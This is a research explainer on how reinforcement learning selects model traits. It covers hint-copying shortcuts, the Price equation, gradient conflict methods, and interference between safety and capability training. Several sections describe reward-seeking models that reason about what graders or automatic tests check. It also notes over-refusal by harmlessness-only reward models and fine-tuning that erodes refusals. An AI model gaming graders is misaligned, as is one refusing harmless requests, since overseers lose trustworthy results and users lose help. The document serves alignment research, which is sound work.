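With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint beats guessing only if hints are right more often than that. The results fit this threshold, but three runs per condition are too few to tell whether hints with 75% accuracy are riskier than hints with 50% accuracy.

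Copying never gave the right answer on the test questions, so rewarding correct answers to those questions would have discouraged it. Copying increased because the updates came from the training questions, where it often earned a reward. Knowing whether a trait would earn a reward in some situation is therefore not enough to predict how it will change there.

Copying also earned less reward in training than accurate calculation would have. In the 50% condition, a model that copied every hint would have answered only half of the training questions correctly, while the control trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly when no hint was given. Runs with the same seed used the same arithmetic problems in every condition, so the hints seem to have crowded out arithmetic in that run, at least when a hint was present. Perhaps copying earned more reward than calculating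 while the model was still bad at arithmetic, and by the time calculating could have earned more, the model rarely did it.

Hint-following is an odd example of a hitchhiker because copying a good hint produces a correct answer, whereas floppy ears don't make a fox tame. It is closer to a shortcut, like the brightness of the dog and cat photographs. A purer test would track a trait, such as a writing style, that accompanies correct answers without helping to produce them. Soubki and colleagues also propose hitchhiking as a cause of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly more broadly, but neither of their two experiments tests that idea.

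### Features that stop changing early

In the other experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with 2 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems and rewarded only correct answers. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into 32,768 separate features, and tracked 15 of them: the five most positively correlated with correct answers before training, the five most negatively correlated, and five with a correlation near zero.

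The positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, while the other five stayed near their starting levels overall. These changes leveled off after about 3 to 5 of the 20 updates, though accuracy on the training problems kept improving.

By the Price equation, if a trait's scores are fixed and the trait stops changing, its covariance with fitness is near zero. So in later updates, the answers that gained probability must have had about the same average feature activity as those that lost it. The correlations at the start predicted the direction of the early changes but not how long they would last. A developer could not have told from the accuracy curve when those changes ended, either.

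The scores were fixed because the researchers trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features. The same text therefore always produced the same feature activity, which eliminated the transmission term. They acknowledge that freezing layers may be impractical in realistic training. Without freezing, the model might start to represent a concept differently, and a detector built for the old representation could miss it.

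### An account of changes, not a forecast

Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the directly measured changes. In the hint experiment, the average final estimate in each condition was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured change. For the internal features, the correlation between estimated and measured changes from one update to the next was 0.98.

These matches show that researchers can estimate the covariance well from a limited sample of outputs. They are much weaker evidence of why a trait changed, because the equation follows from the definitions of an average and a probability and would hold even if the updates were random.

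Developers also can't use the equation to forecast a training run. The factor w compares an output's probability at two successive checkpoints, so they can calculate it only once they have the later one. When 75% of the hints were right, two runs ended up following almost every wrong hint and one did not. The equation can account for both outcomes afterward, but developers could not have used it to predict which run would do what. For a forecast, they would also need a rule for how the covariance changes during training, which Soubki and colleagues leave to future work.

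The equation is still useful for monitoring. Developers could measure the selection of an unwanted trait as training proceeds and intervene while the trait is still rare. One possible intervention, which Soubki and colleagues suggest but did not test, is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward = task reward − λ × trait score

where λ sets the size of the penalty. This can only suppress what the score detects. If the score measured flattery and caught only its obvious forms, training would still allow subtler flattery to spread.

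### Does varied training favor reward-seeking?

The Price equation gives the size of a change, but developers also need to know which part of training caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for finding this out. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the causes of misaligned traits. The researchers tested it on several RL pipelines and models.

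The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments (kinds of task, each with its grader), such as seeking reward. A reward-seeking model habitually reasons about how to get a high score and acts on that reasoning. For instance, before writing code, it might consider what the automatic tests will check. Such a model may behave badly outside training.

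A simple example illustrates why the variety of environments could matter. Suppose developers can run only 1,000 updates and divide them equally among the environments. A local skill helps only in the environment where the model learned it. A transferable skill also improves with each update in any other environment, by a tenth as much.

| Number of environments | Practice for a local skill | Practice for a transferable skill |
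|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 updates | 1,000 updates |
| 10 | 100 | 190 |
| 100 | 10 | 109 |

With 100 environments, the transferable skill gets nearly 11 times as much practice in each environment as a local skill does, although total training hasn't changed.

*Physics of RL* (2026), an earlier essay, builds this idea into a toy model of reward-seeking. In each environment, the model reasons about reward with probability q. If it earns R on average when it does so and L when it doesn't, its expected reward is

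J = qR + (1 − q)L

RL raises q when R is larger than L. R and L also rise with practice, each faster the more often the model uses that approach. Since q starts very small, the model at first practices local skills almost entirely.

Reward-seeking can still crowd out the local skill in a single environment if it starts out earning more reward and the local skill doesn't catch up in time. It can also do so without an initial advantage if it improves much faster. But a model doesn't have to become a reward-seeker to score well, even after unlimited training. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every situation in training and never represent the idea of reward.

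In the toy model, adding environments helps reward-seeking if reward-seeking transfers better than local skills do. The essay calls the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins the critical diversity. This number is higher when reward-seeking starts out rarer, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. For example, if making reward-seeking ten times rarer tripled the critical diversity, making it a hundred times rarer would raise it about ninefold. The pattern was similar in simulations where environments varied and skills transferred more between similar ones.

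These scaling laws depend heavily on their assumptions. In the simulations with varied environments, reward-seeking gets more reward on average than local skills and transfers at least as well. In the toy model, every answer is also either reward-seeking or not, and improving at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a model that does think about it. The essay calls this last assumption probably "pretty unrealistic" and suggests that dropping it would make reward-seeking win more easily.

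One reader commented that the essay overlooks the effort that reasoning about reward may take. If this reasoning takes effort and adds little to the local skills it relies on, RL should favor improving those skills directly. The reader noted that arithmetic probably generalizes well too, without being reward-seeking. Varied training could also favor a general habit of doing what the user asked. Which general strategy training favors would depend on how much reward each one gets and, as in Geodesic's toy model, on which is more common at the start. Reward-seeking has its clearest advantage when a model can satisfy the grader without doing the task, so better graders might reduce the risk without making training less varied.

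Such strategies can also be described as cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that this vocabulary may fit how training works better than the current one and so help alignment research. Researchers would still have to measure the patterns, and *Physics of RL* proposes starting with small language models deliberately given some tendency to seek reward. Researchers could train these models on one environment, then on several, and check whether reward-seeking needs a smaller initial advantage when there are more environments.

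A study of OpenAI's o3 found that later checkpoints sided more with their grader, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3. Both compared checkpoints from a model's existing training and did not vary the number of environments, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

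## How is gradient conflict detected, and does removing it help?

Developers detect gradient conflict by computing each behavior's gradient separately and comparing the directions. They can then remove the conflict from every update, which seemed to help a lot in early tests. Later studies found that training on a carefully tuned weighted sum of the losses usually works as well. One behavior can crowd out another without any conflict, so testing for conflict can miss the problem.

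### Measuring the angle at a checkpoint

The basic test is to take a checkpoint, compute a gradient for each of two behaviors from a batch of examples, and calculate the cosine between the gradients. A negative cosine means they conflict. A few extra gradients per checkpoint require little compute compared with the training run, but they take up a lot of memory. For a model the size of Beam, one gradient takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per number.

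Small batches make the cosine unreliable. Because a batch is a sample, the measured gradient is the true gradient plus a random error. In a large network, the errors from two separate batches are nearly at right angles to each other and to both true gradients. They barely change the dot product, but they make both measured gradients longer, which moves the cosine toward zero.

Suppose the true gradients of two behaviors have length 1 and a cosine of −0.5, and the noise in each measured gradient has length 3. The measured gradients are then about 3.2 long and their cosine is about −0.05, so strong conflict can look like almost none. With nine times as many examples, the noise shrinks to length 1 and the cosine is about −0.25. Comparing two batches of the same behavior helps show how much the noise matters. Their cosine would be 1 without noise, but is about 0.1 with the small batches. Dividing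 −0.05 by 0.1 recovers the true value of −0.5.

Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, averaged their gradient cosines over 200 random batches. Averaging the cosines makes the estimate steadier, but it does not undo the shrinkage when the gradients come from separate batches. Correcting that requires averaging the gradients before computing the cosine.

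We should also expect cosines near zero between the gradients of unrelated behaviors. Two random vectors with a million entries typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero, and it is negative half the time, so the sign of a tiny cosine means little on its own.

Gradient conflict can change during training, so even an accurate measurement at one checkpoint can misrepresent the whole run. In *TRINITY* (2026), a model learned to pick out video highlights using three losses. The cosines between their gradients were negative early in training and then settled near zero. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that gradient cosines started high and declined during language model pretraining.

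*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) argues that gradients can be used to tell how two tasks are related only if the tasks share at least about 30% of their training examples. Coding problems and harmful requests share almost no examples. A negative dot product between their gradients would still mean that a small training step on one task makes performance on the other worse. But the conflict might come from superficial differences between the datasets, such as their format, and would then be little evidence of whether the behaviors are compatible.

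### Conflict in single layers and over many steps

The dot product of two gradients is the sum of their dot products in each layer. If one layer contributes +5 and another −3, the total is +2, so a test of the whole network misses the conflict in the second layer. Measuring each layer separately reveals it. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) reports that conflicts between languages were concentrated in a few layers. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), conflicts between chat and math during RL also varied a lot across parts of the network.

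Two behaviors' gradients can conflict in one layer without either behavior suffering, because the loss depends on all the layers together. If the dot products of the two gradients in each layer add up to a positive number, a small gradient step for one behavior also helps the other.

Two gradients can also conflict on single parameters when their overall cosine is positive. The gradients (4, 1, −1) and (4, −1, 1) have a cosine of 0.78, but they have opposite signs on two of the three parameters. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes this pattern in a model trained on differently worded versions of the same tasks. The cosines were always positive and fairly high, yet many individual entries had opposite signs.

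Another measure is the share of training steps on which the gradients have a negative cosine. Unrelated gradients would have a negative cosine about half the time. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports a share only slightly higher than that, 53.8%, for a model that writes radiology reports, and treats it as confirmation that report writing conflicts with the model's other clinical tasks. The share also ignores the size of each conflict. If nine steps have a dot product of −0.1 and a tenth has +2, 90% of the steps conflict, but the two behaviors help each other overall.

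### Taking a trial step

A more direct test is to take a step for one behavior and see what happens to the other's loss. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, define the affinity of behavior i for behavior j as

Z = 1 − (loss of j after a step for i) / (loss of j before it)

A positive value means that the step helped j. The trial step is then undone, and training continues as usual.

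In the earlier example, the capability had the gradient (3, 0) and the safety behavior had (−1, 1). A capability step of size 0.01 moves the parameters by (−0.03, 0) and raises the safety loss by 0.03. If the safety loss started at 0.60, the affinity is 1 − 0.63/0.60 = −0.05. A safety step of the same size also raises the capability loss by 0.03, but if that loss started at 2.00, the affinity is −0.015. The same conflict can therefore raise one behavior's loss by a larger fraction than the other's, a difference the cosine doesn't measure.

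Fifty and colleagues used affinities to decide which tasks should share a network. While training one network to recognize nine attributes in photographs of celebrities, they measured the affinities, then divided the attributes into groups that helped each other. Networks trained on these groups were on average 5.13% more accurate than networks trained on random groups. Measuring every tenth step worked as well as measuring every step and was about three times as fast. Measuring only during the first quarter of training reduced the gain to 3.67%, because the affinities changed later.

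The affinities were informative but far from perfect. Fifty and colleagues used them to choose a single training partner for each of nine attributes, and the choice was the best partner for two attributes and the worst for one. The best groups also depended on the training settings. Those that were best at twice the usual learning rate were between 1.2% and 3.2% less accurate than those that were best at the usual rate.

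A trial step has the advantage that developers can take it with the optimizer they use in training. The cosine between two gradients predicts the effect of a plain gradient descent step, but common optimizers rescale each parameter's update. Suppose the capability gradient is (10, 1) and the safety gradient is (1, −5). The cosine is about 0.10, so a small plain step on capability slightly lowers the safety loss. An optimizer that keeps only the signs of the capability gradient lowers both parameters by the same amount, say 0.01, which raises the safety loss by 0.04. Adam falls between plain gradient descent and this sign-only optimizer, so an Adam step on capability can raise the safety loss even when the cosine is positive.

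Many optimizers also use momentum, which carries over part of their previous updates. *Improved optimization strategies for deep Multi-Task Networks* (2021) points out that a step meant for one task is then partly determined by earlier gradients from the others. A fair test would compare two trial steps with the same momentum, one with the capability gradient and one without it.

A trial step cannot predict a whole training run, so some researchers combine such measurements with real runs. In *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026) first estimate the gains from joint training using the similarity of the tasks' updates. They then train a few groups of tasks jointly, measure the actual gains, and use them to correct the estimates for the remaining groups.

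### Gradient surgery

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing conflict with a method called gradient surgery, or PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each one the part that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − [(g₁ · g₂) / (g₂ · g₂)] g₂

and likewise for g₂. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

In our example, the dot product is −3. The safety gradient's squared length is 2, so the capability gradient becomes (3, 0) + 1.5 × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5). The capability gradient's squared length is 9, so the safety gradient becomes (−1, 1) + ⅓ × (3, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum is (1.5, 2.5). A step of size 0.01 against this sum lowers the capability loss by 0.045 and the safety loss by 0.01, whereas a step against the ordinary sum raised the safety loss by 0.01.

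With two behaviors, a small enough step after gradient surgery never makes either worse. With three or more, removing a gradient's conflict with one other gradient can create a conflict with a third, so PCGrad goes through the other gradients in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that the random order matters a lot in practice, and suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

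Surgery can also stop training too early. If the gradients are (2, 0) and (−1, 0), they point in opposite directions, so surgery reduces both to zero. The ordinary sum, (1, 0), would still lower the total loss. Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad can get stuck at such a point, but they expect the noise in real gradients to prevent this.

"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" hypothesizes that conflict does serious damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply upward. It does not claim that conflict is harmful by itself. Because of the curvature, a step helps the behavior with the larger gradient less than that gradient predicts, and harms the other behavior more than its gradient predicts.

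In the first experiments, networks trained with PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in one set of simulated robot-arm tasks and about 70% of the tasks in a set of 50. Networks trained on the ordinary sum of the task gradients learned fewer than half of the tasks in each set.

### Other ways to balance an update

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) looks for the update that most helps the worst-off task. According to *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026), it searches only within a fixed distance of the average gradient. Nash-MTL treats the conflict as a bargaining game and, according to *GRAPE* (2025), maximizes the product of the tasks' improvements. GradNorm rescales the gradients without changing their directions, so that all tasks learn at a similar rate.

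An older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), chooses the weights that make the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible. In our example, the weights are about 0.29 for the capability and 0.71 for safety, and both losses then fall at the same rate.

| Method | Capability weight | Safety weight | Change in capability loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
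| Ordinary sum | 1 | 1 | −0.06 | +0.01 |
| PCGrad | 1.33 | 2.5 | −0.045 | −0.01 |
| MGDA | 0.29 | 0.71 | −0.005 | −0.005 |

The table lists PCGrad as a pair of weights because its update, (1.5, 2.5), is 1.33 × (3, 0) + 2.5 × (−1, 1). Giving safety 1.875 times the weight of the capability would produce an update in the same direction. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that PCGrad always amounts to changing the tasks' weights from step to step.

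If the two gradients have the same length, PCGrad increases the weight on each equally, so it only makes the update longer, as a higher learning rate would. It also does very little when the cosine between the gradients is close to zero. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) shows this mathematically and reports that gradient surgery improved its video model only marginally.

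### A tuned weighted sum does as well

If these methods mostly change the task weights, a developer may be able to get the same results by choosing good weights at the start. Kurin and colleagues tested an even simpler option, adding the task losses with equal weights. They compared it with PCGrad, MGDA and several other methods on handwritten digits, celebrity photographs, street scenes and the robot-arm tasks, giving every method the usual protections against overfitting where these helped. None of the specialized methods consistently beat the equal-weight sum.

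The robot-arm result contradicts the one from Yu and colleagues. Kurin and colleagues stored more past experience, rescaled the rewards and penalized large weights in part of the network. With these changes, the plain sum did about as well as PCGrad on both sets of tasks. A run on the 50-task set took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. On the celebrity photographs, which have 40 attributes, PCGrad was about 35 times slower because it computes a separate gradient for each attribute.

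Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion but stressed the choice of weights. They trained small models to translate English into both French and Chinese, with 10% to 90% of the examples in French. They plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other, which gave a curve of possible trade-offs. The specialized methods all fell on that curve, so for each method, some fixed weighting could reach the same trade-off.

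In translation from English to French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, a weighted sum with a split of roughly 30 to 70 did clearly better on new sentences than any specialized method. Computing separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. When Xin and colleagues instead used that computing time to train a model with four times as many layers, the larger model did better on both languages.

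They suspect that many earlier gains came from poorly tuned comparisons. Published error rates on the celebrity photographs differ widely even for the same method:

| Method | Average error in earlier studies | Average error in Xin and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 8.7% to 10.0% | 9.23% |
| PCGrad | 8.7% to 10.0% | 9.35% |
| MGDA | 8.3% to 10.8% | 9.53% |

The earlier results for the weighted sum span a range more than ten times as large as the gap Xin and colleagues measured between it and PCGrad. Trying only three learning rates, as many studies do, also added six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore appear to win just because its learning rate suited it better.

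Kurin and colleagues think the specialized methods may sometimes help by reducing overfitting. One of these methods, GradDrop, randomly drops gradient entries so that the remaining ones agree in sign. Dropping entries regardless of sign worked almost as well, which suggests the benefit did not come from removing conflict.

Mueller and colleagues found more evidence that conflict is a poor predictor of final performance. They trained networks to classify several kinds of images and varied which tasks were trained together. More conflict was associated with worse results on several measures of how training was going, but it had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. Networks recognized types of fish most accurately when they were also trained on the tasks that conflicted most with fish recognition. *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025)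 likewise reports that gradients became better aligned without a matching gain in performance.

These results may carry over less well to language model pretraining. In the image experiments, networks saw the same examples many times, so they could fit the training data well and still do badly on new images. In pretraining, a model sees most of its text only a few times, so its training loss better predicts how well it does on new text.

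### What a weighted sum can miss

Minimizing a weighted sum of losses can't produce some trade-offs, whatever the weights. Suppose a network can end up with one of three pairs of losses on two tasks: (1, 9), (9, 1) or (6, 6). The pair (6, 6) is a reasonable choice, because neither of the others is better on both tasks. But its weighted average is always 6, and with any weights, at least one of the other pairs averages 5 or less. Minimizing the weighted sum will therefore always produce a network that is good at one task and bad at the other.

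*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen in small linear networks. In one experiment, a network with a single hidden unit predicted three forces in a robot arm. The results from 100,000 random weightings clustered around networks that were good at only one or two of the predictions. MGDA found a more balanced solution that none of the weightings reached.

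The proof covers only networks whose hidden layer has either one unit or one fewer unit than there are tasks, and it requires all tasks to share the same inputs. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once, so the problem does not arise. Hu and colleagues do not dispute the experiments by Xin and colleagues, but they point out that nobody has a theory of why weighted sums work so well in modern networks.

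A more practical objection is that finding good weights takes a lot of compute. Xin and colleagues trained 54 models for each trade-off curve, which is impractical for a large language model. *AutoScale* (2025) calls the search for weights a major open challenge and proposes a way to find them within a single run. Specialized methods could still be useful if they reliably picked a good trade-off the first time, but in Xin and colleagues' tests, the best method depended on the importance assigned to each language.

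### Tests on language models

Newer studies of language models disagree about how common conflict is, partly because they examine different stages of training. Li and colleagues pretrained models with up to a billion parameters on text in six languages, or on English text from six kinds of sources. Cosines between the gradients for different languages rarely fell below −0.1, and those for different English sources were mostly positive. PCGrad performed about as well as ordinary mixing because there was almost no conflict to remove.

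Adjusting the mixture of data during training, based on the size and noisiness of each source's gradient, gave better results. On English and Hindi text, it raised average accuracy on later tests by 7.1% and reached the accuracy of ordinary mixing 1.9 times faster. But every source in these experiments trained the same basic behavior, predicting the next token, so the results don't show whether training a model to refuse requests conflicts with training it to code.

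Conflict seems to be more common in later stages of training. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* reports frequent conflicts between chat and math gradients during RL, and applies gradient surgery separately to each part of the network. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* resolves conflicts in one small block of parameters at a time. This also solves the memory problem, because training never requires storing a complete gradient for each language. Neither paper establishes whether well-chosen fixed loss weights would have worked as well.

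*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that tasks interfere much more in supervised fine-tuning than in RL. This seems to contradict Schaul and colleagues' toy model, in which RL makes crowding-out worse. The disagreement probably arises because they measure different things. The 2026 paper measures interference by the dot product of the tasks' gradients, which shrinks when the gradients are small.

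Suppose the network in the toy model helps with half of the coding requests and refuses a tenth of the harmful ones. The dot product of the coding and refusal gradients is then −0.45 in supervised training and −0.0225 in RL, so interference is 20 times smaller in RL. But the refusal gradient's dot product with itself, which determines how much refusals gain from their own training, is 100 times smaller (0.0162 instead of 1.62). This gain outweighs the interference in supervised training but not in RL, so refusals get worse in RL. A behavior can therefore get worse even when the dot product is small, if its own gradient is too small to outweigh the interference.

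### Crowding-out without a negative cosine

The cosine between two gradients doesn't depend on their lengths, but many causes of crowding-out affect only the length. Gradient starvation and the rarity of a behavior in RL are two examples. If all of a model's answers to the test requests get the same score, the safety gradient is zero and the cosine is undefined.

| Cause of crowding-out | Effect on the weaker behavior | Cosine |
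|---|---|---|
| Gradient conflict | Other updates push it back | Negative |
| Gradient starvation | Its gradient shrinks | Can be zero or positive |
| Rare behavior in RL | Its gradient is tiny or zero | Unreliable or undefined |
| Much larger gradient for another behavior | It gets a small share of a limited update | Can be zero or positive |

In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with RL on several tasks, using each task equally often, and found large differences in gradient size between tasks. In one experiment, the gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 5.7 times as long as the gradient for harder math (33 times in squared length).

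Suppose two behaviors have gradients of lengths 5.7 and 1, at right angles to each other. Their cosine is zero, and with a fixed step size, neither behavior affects the other. But developers often cap the length of each update to keep training stable. If the cap is 1, the weaker behavior moves only 17% as far per update as it would alone. PCGrad would change nothing, because there is no conflict to remove.

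Wu and colleagues found no relationship across tasks between the size of the gradient and how much the model had left to learn, which might have justified the larger gradients. Arithmetic had a large gradient but improved the least in the second half of training. When they gave more practice to tasks with larger gradients, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the math tasks fell from 69.7% to 66.0%. They did not explain why some tasks produce larger gradients. They mainly compared two ways of mixing tasks, so we don't know how much each task would have improved if trained alone.

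*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) describes what looks like crowding-out with little gradient conflict. A network learned to predict both the hardness and the electrical resistivity of alloys, with about 800 examples for hardness. When the number of resistivity examples rose from 5,000 to about 52,000 and the hardness data stayed the same, the share of the variation in hardness that the network explained fell from 87% to 67%. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients was only slightly negative, so the growing imbalance in data is a more likely cause than conflict.

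A small gradient can mean that a model has mastered a behavior or that it has barely started to learn it, so developers also need to measure performance. In Schaul and colleagues' toy model, the RL gradient is equally small when a model refuses 1% of harmful requests and when it refuses 99%.

These measurements, even combined, can't replace a matched comparison of training with and without the other behavior. A version of that comparison that takes less compute starts both runs from a checkpoint of the joint run and continues for a few hundred updates, with capability data in only one of them. This can show whether capability training is holding back refusals at that point. It can't detect damage from earlier in training, because both runs start with that damage.

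## Do safety and capability training interfere with each other?

Safety and capability training can interfere in both directions, and the effect depends heavily on whether developers train the two together or one after the other. Joint training may crowd out one of the behaviors. Later training may cause a model that already refuses harmful requests to stop refusing them, and it has produced the more dramatic failures. Training on a hundred ordinary examples can be enough to make a model comply with most harmful requests, though training on ten safety examples can undo this.

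### One grader for helpfulness and harmlessness

The best controlled evidence on joint training comes from reward models, which are networks that grade answers in RL. They learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) started from six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each one on pairs about helpfulness, pairs about harmlessness, or both sets together. Because the combined data contained both sets in full, this is close to a clean test of crowding-out.

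Each reward model was then tested on new pairs of the kind it had trained on, where a random guess is right 50% of the time.

| Starting model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
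| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |

If a mixed model had learned each kind of pair as well as the specialist did, its score would lie between the two specialists' scores. All six mixed models scored below both. Among the SmolLM2 models, the gap shrank with size and nearly closed in the largest model. But among the GPT-2 models, it was widest in the largest model, so we can't conclude that larger models avoid the problem.

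Tests on other datasets show which behavior suffered. The table gives the average share of pairs in which a reward model preferred the right answer:

| Right answer | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refuse an offensive request | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Refuse a harmful request (XSTest) | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
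| Answer a harmless request that sounds alarming (XSTest) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

The mixed models lost a lot of accuracy on dangerous requests, where they preferred the wrong answer more often than not. They lost much less on helpfulness, averaging about 50% across 17 tests, compared with 51% for the helpfulness specialists.

However, the harmlessness specialists scored high because they preferred refusals almost everywhere, not because they had good judgment. Averaged over the two XSTest rows, each type of specialist scores about 52% or less, while the mixed models score 75%. Joint training made the models less consistent at both refusing and helping, but it taught them to tell some of the cases apart.

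Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the mixed models correctly answered only about 57% to 62% of the test items that at least one specialist answered correctly. This probably overstates the interference, because when there are only two answers to choose from, a model that always refuses and a model that never refuses will together get every item right.

The researchers looked for a cause inside the networks by listing the 10% of each specialist's neurons that were most active on its own data. The lists for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off neurons that were on only one list lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Some of that difference is due to group size, since a 50% overlap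 makes the shared group about twice as large as the group unique to either list.

They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed models. The two specialists' activity usually pushed a mixed model's accuracy in opposite directions on harmlessness tests, but there was hardly any pattern on helpfulness tests. The two behaviors therefore seem to compete for the same neurons, at least when the choice is whether to refuse.

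### Conflict-aware training on preferences

Developers can also skip the reward model and train a language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with separate losses for helpfulness and harmlessness. It compares a plain weighted sum of the losses with a variant of CAGrad, which corrects each update in favor of the worst-off behavior.

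The ordinary CAGrad correction can overcorrect, favoring the behavior the developer cares about less. For example, if a developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, CAGrad might build its correction with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Chen and colleagues cap each of these weights at the developer's own, so the correction would use 0.3 and 0.2.

They trained four models with 4 billion parameters each, using five weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The capped method generally achieved a better trade-off between the two than the weighted sum. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the capped models were slightly less harmless than the others but much more helpful. A judge model that prioritized harmlessness preferred their answers to those of two comparison methods, including the weighted sum, in 43% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the weights.

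Chen and colleagues compared whole trade-off curves, which avoids the common mistake of crediting a new method with a gain that different weights would also have produced. But they tuned the size of the correction separately for different groups of models, a setting that a weighted sum doesn't have. Unequal tuning can create an apparent advantage, as Xin and colleagues found with older methods.

### The alignment tax

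The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the capability a model loses through safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably" cause. According to the survey, the first comprehensive study of the tax found that RL from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. More recent results suggest that the tax is common but avoidable, and that much of it depends on how the safety data is written.

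Some of the largest losses occur in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason and fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful requests with safer responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, each response was a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while the responses in the other, SafeChain, included long reasoning.

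They measured accuracy on three reasoning tests and the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests a model complies with (lower is safer).

| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

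Reasoning training made the model much less safe, and safety training then made it worse at reasoning. Because the two were done in sequence, both losses are forgetting rather than crowding-out.

Training on DirectRefusal left the model less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason, probably because it learned to stop after one short thought, whatever the question. Huang and colleagues report no control trained on harmless questions with equally short thoughts, which would have separated the effect of refusing from the effect of thinking less.

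In the same paper, SafeChain lowered the accuracy of a different reasoning model, LIMO, on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the attack success rate went from 29.5% to 30.5%. This loss of capability without any gain in safety is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability is lost in exchange for safety.

A DeepSeek model trained on the same data lost only one point of accuracy. SafeChain's responses came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that data resembling a model's own output does less damage. But the safety gain was also small. Attack success fell from 50.7% to 42.1%.

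*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether safety training harms reasoning less when the safety data is rewritten to match the target model's own output. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher with the rewritten data than after ordinary fine-tuning on the DirectRefusal dataset, and 21.2% higher for another dataset, while the models stayed about as safe. Models also lost more reasoning ability when the safety data differed more from their own output.

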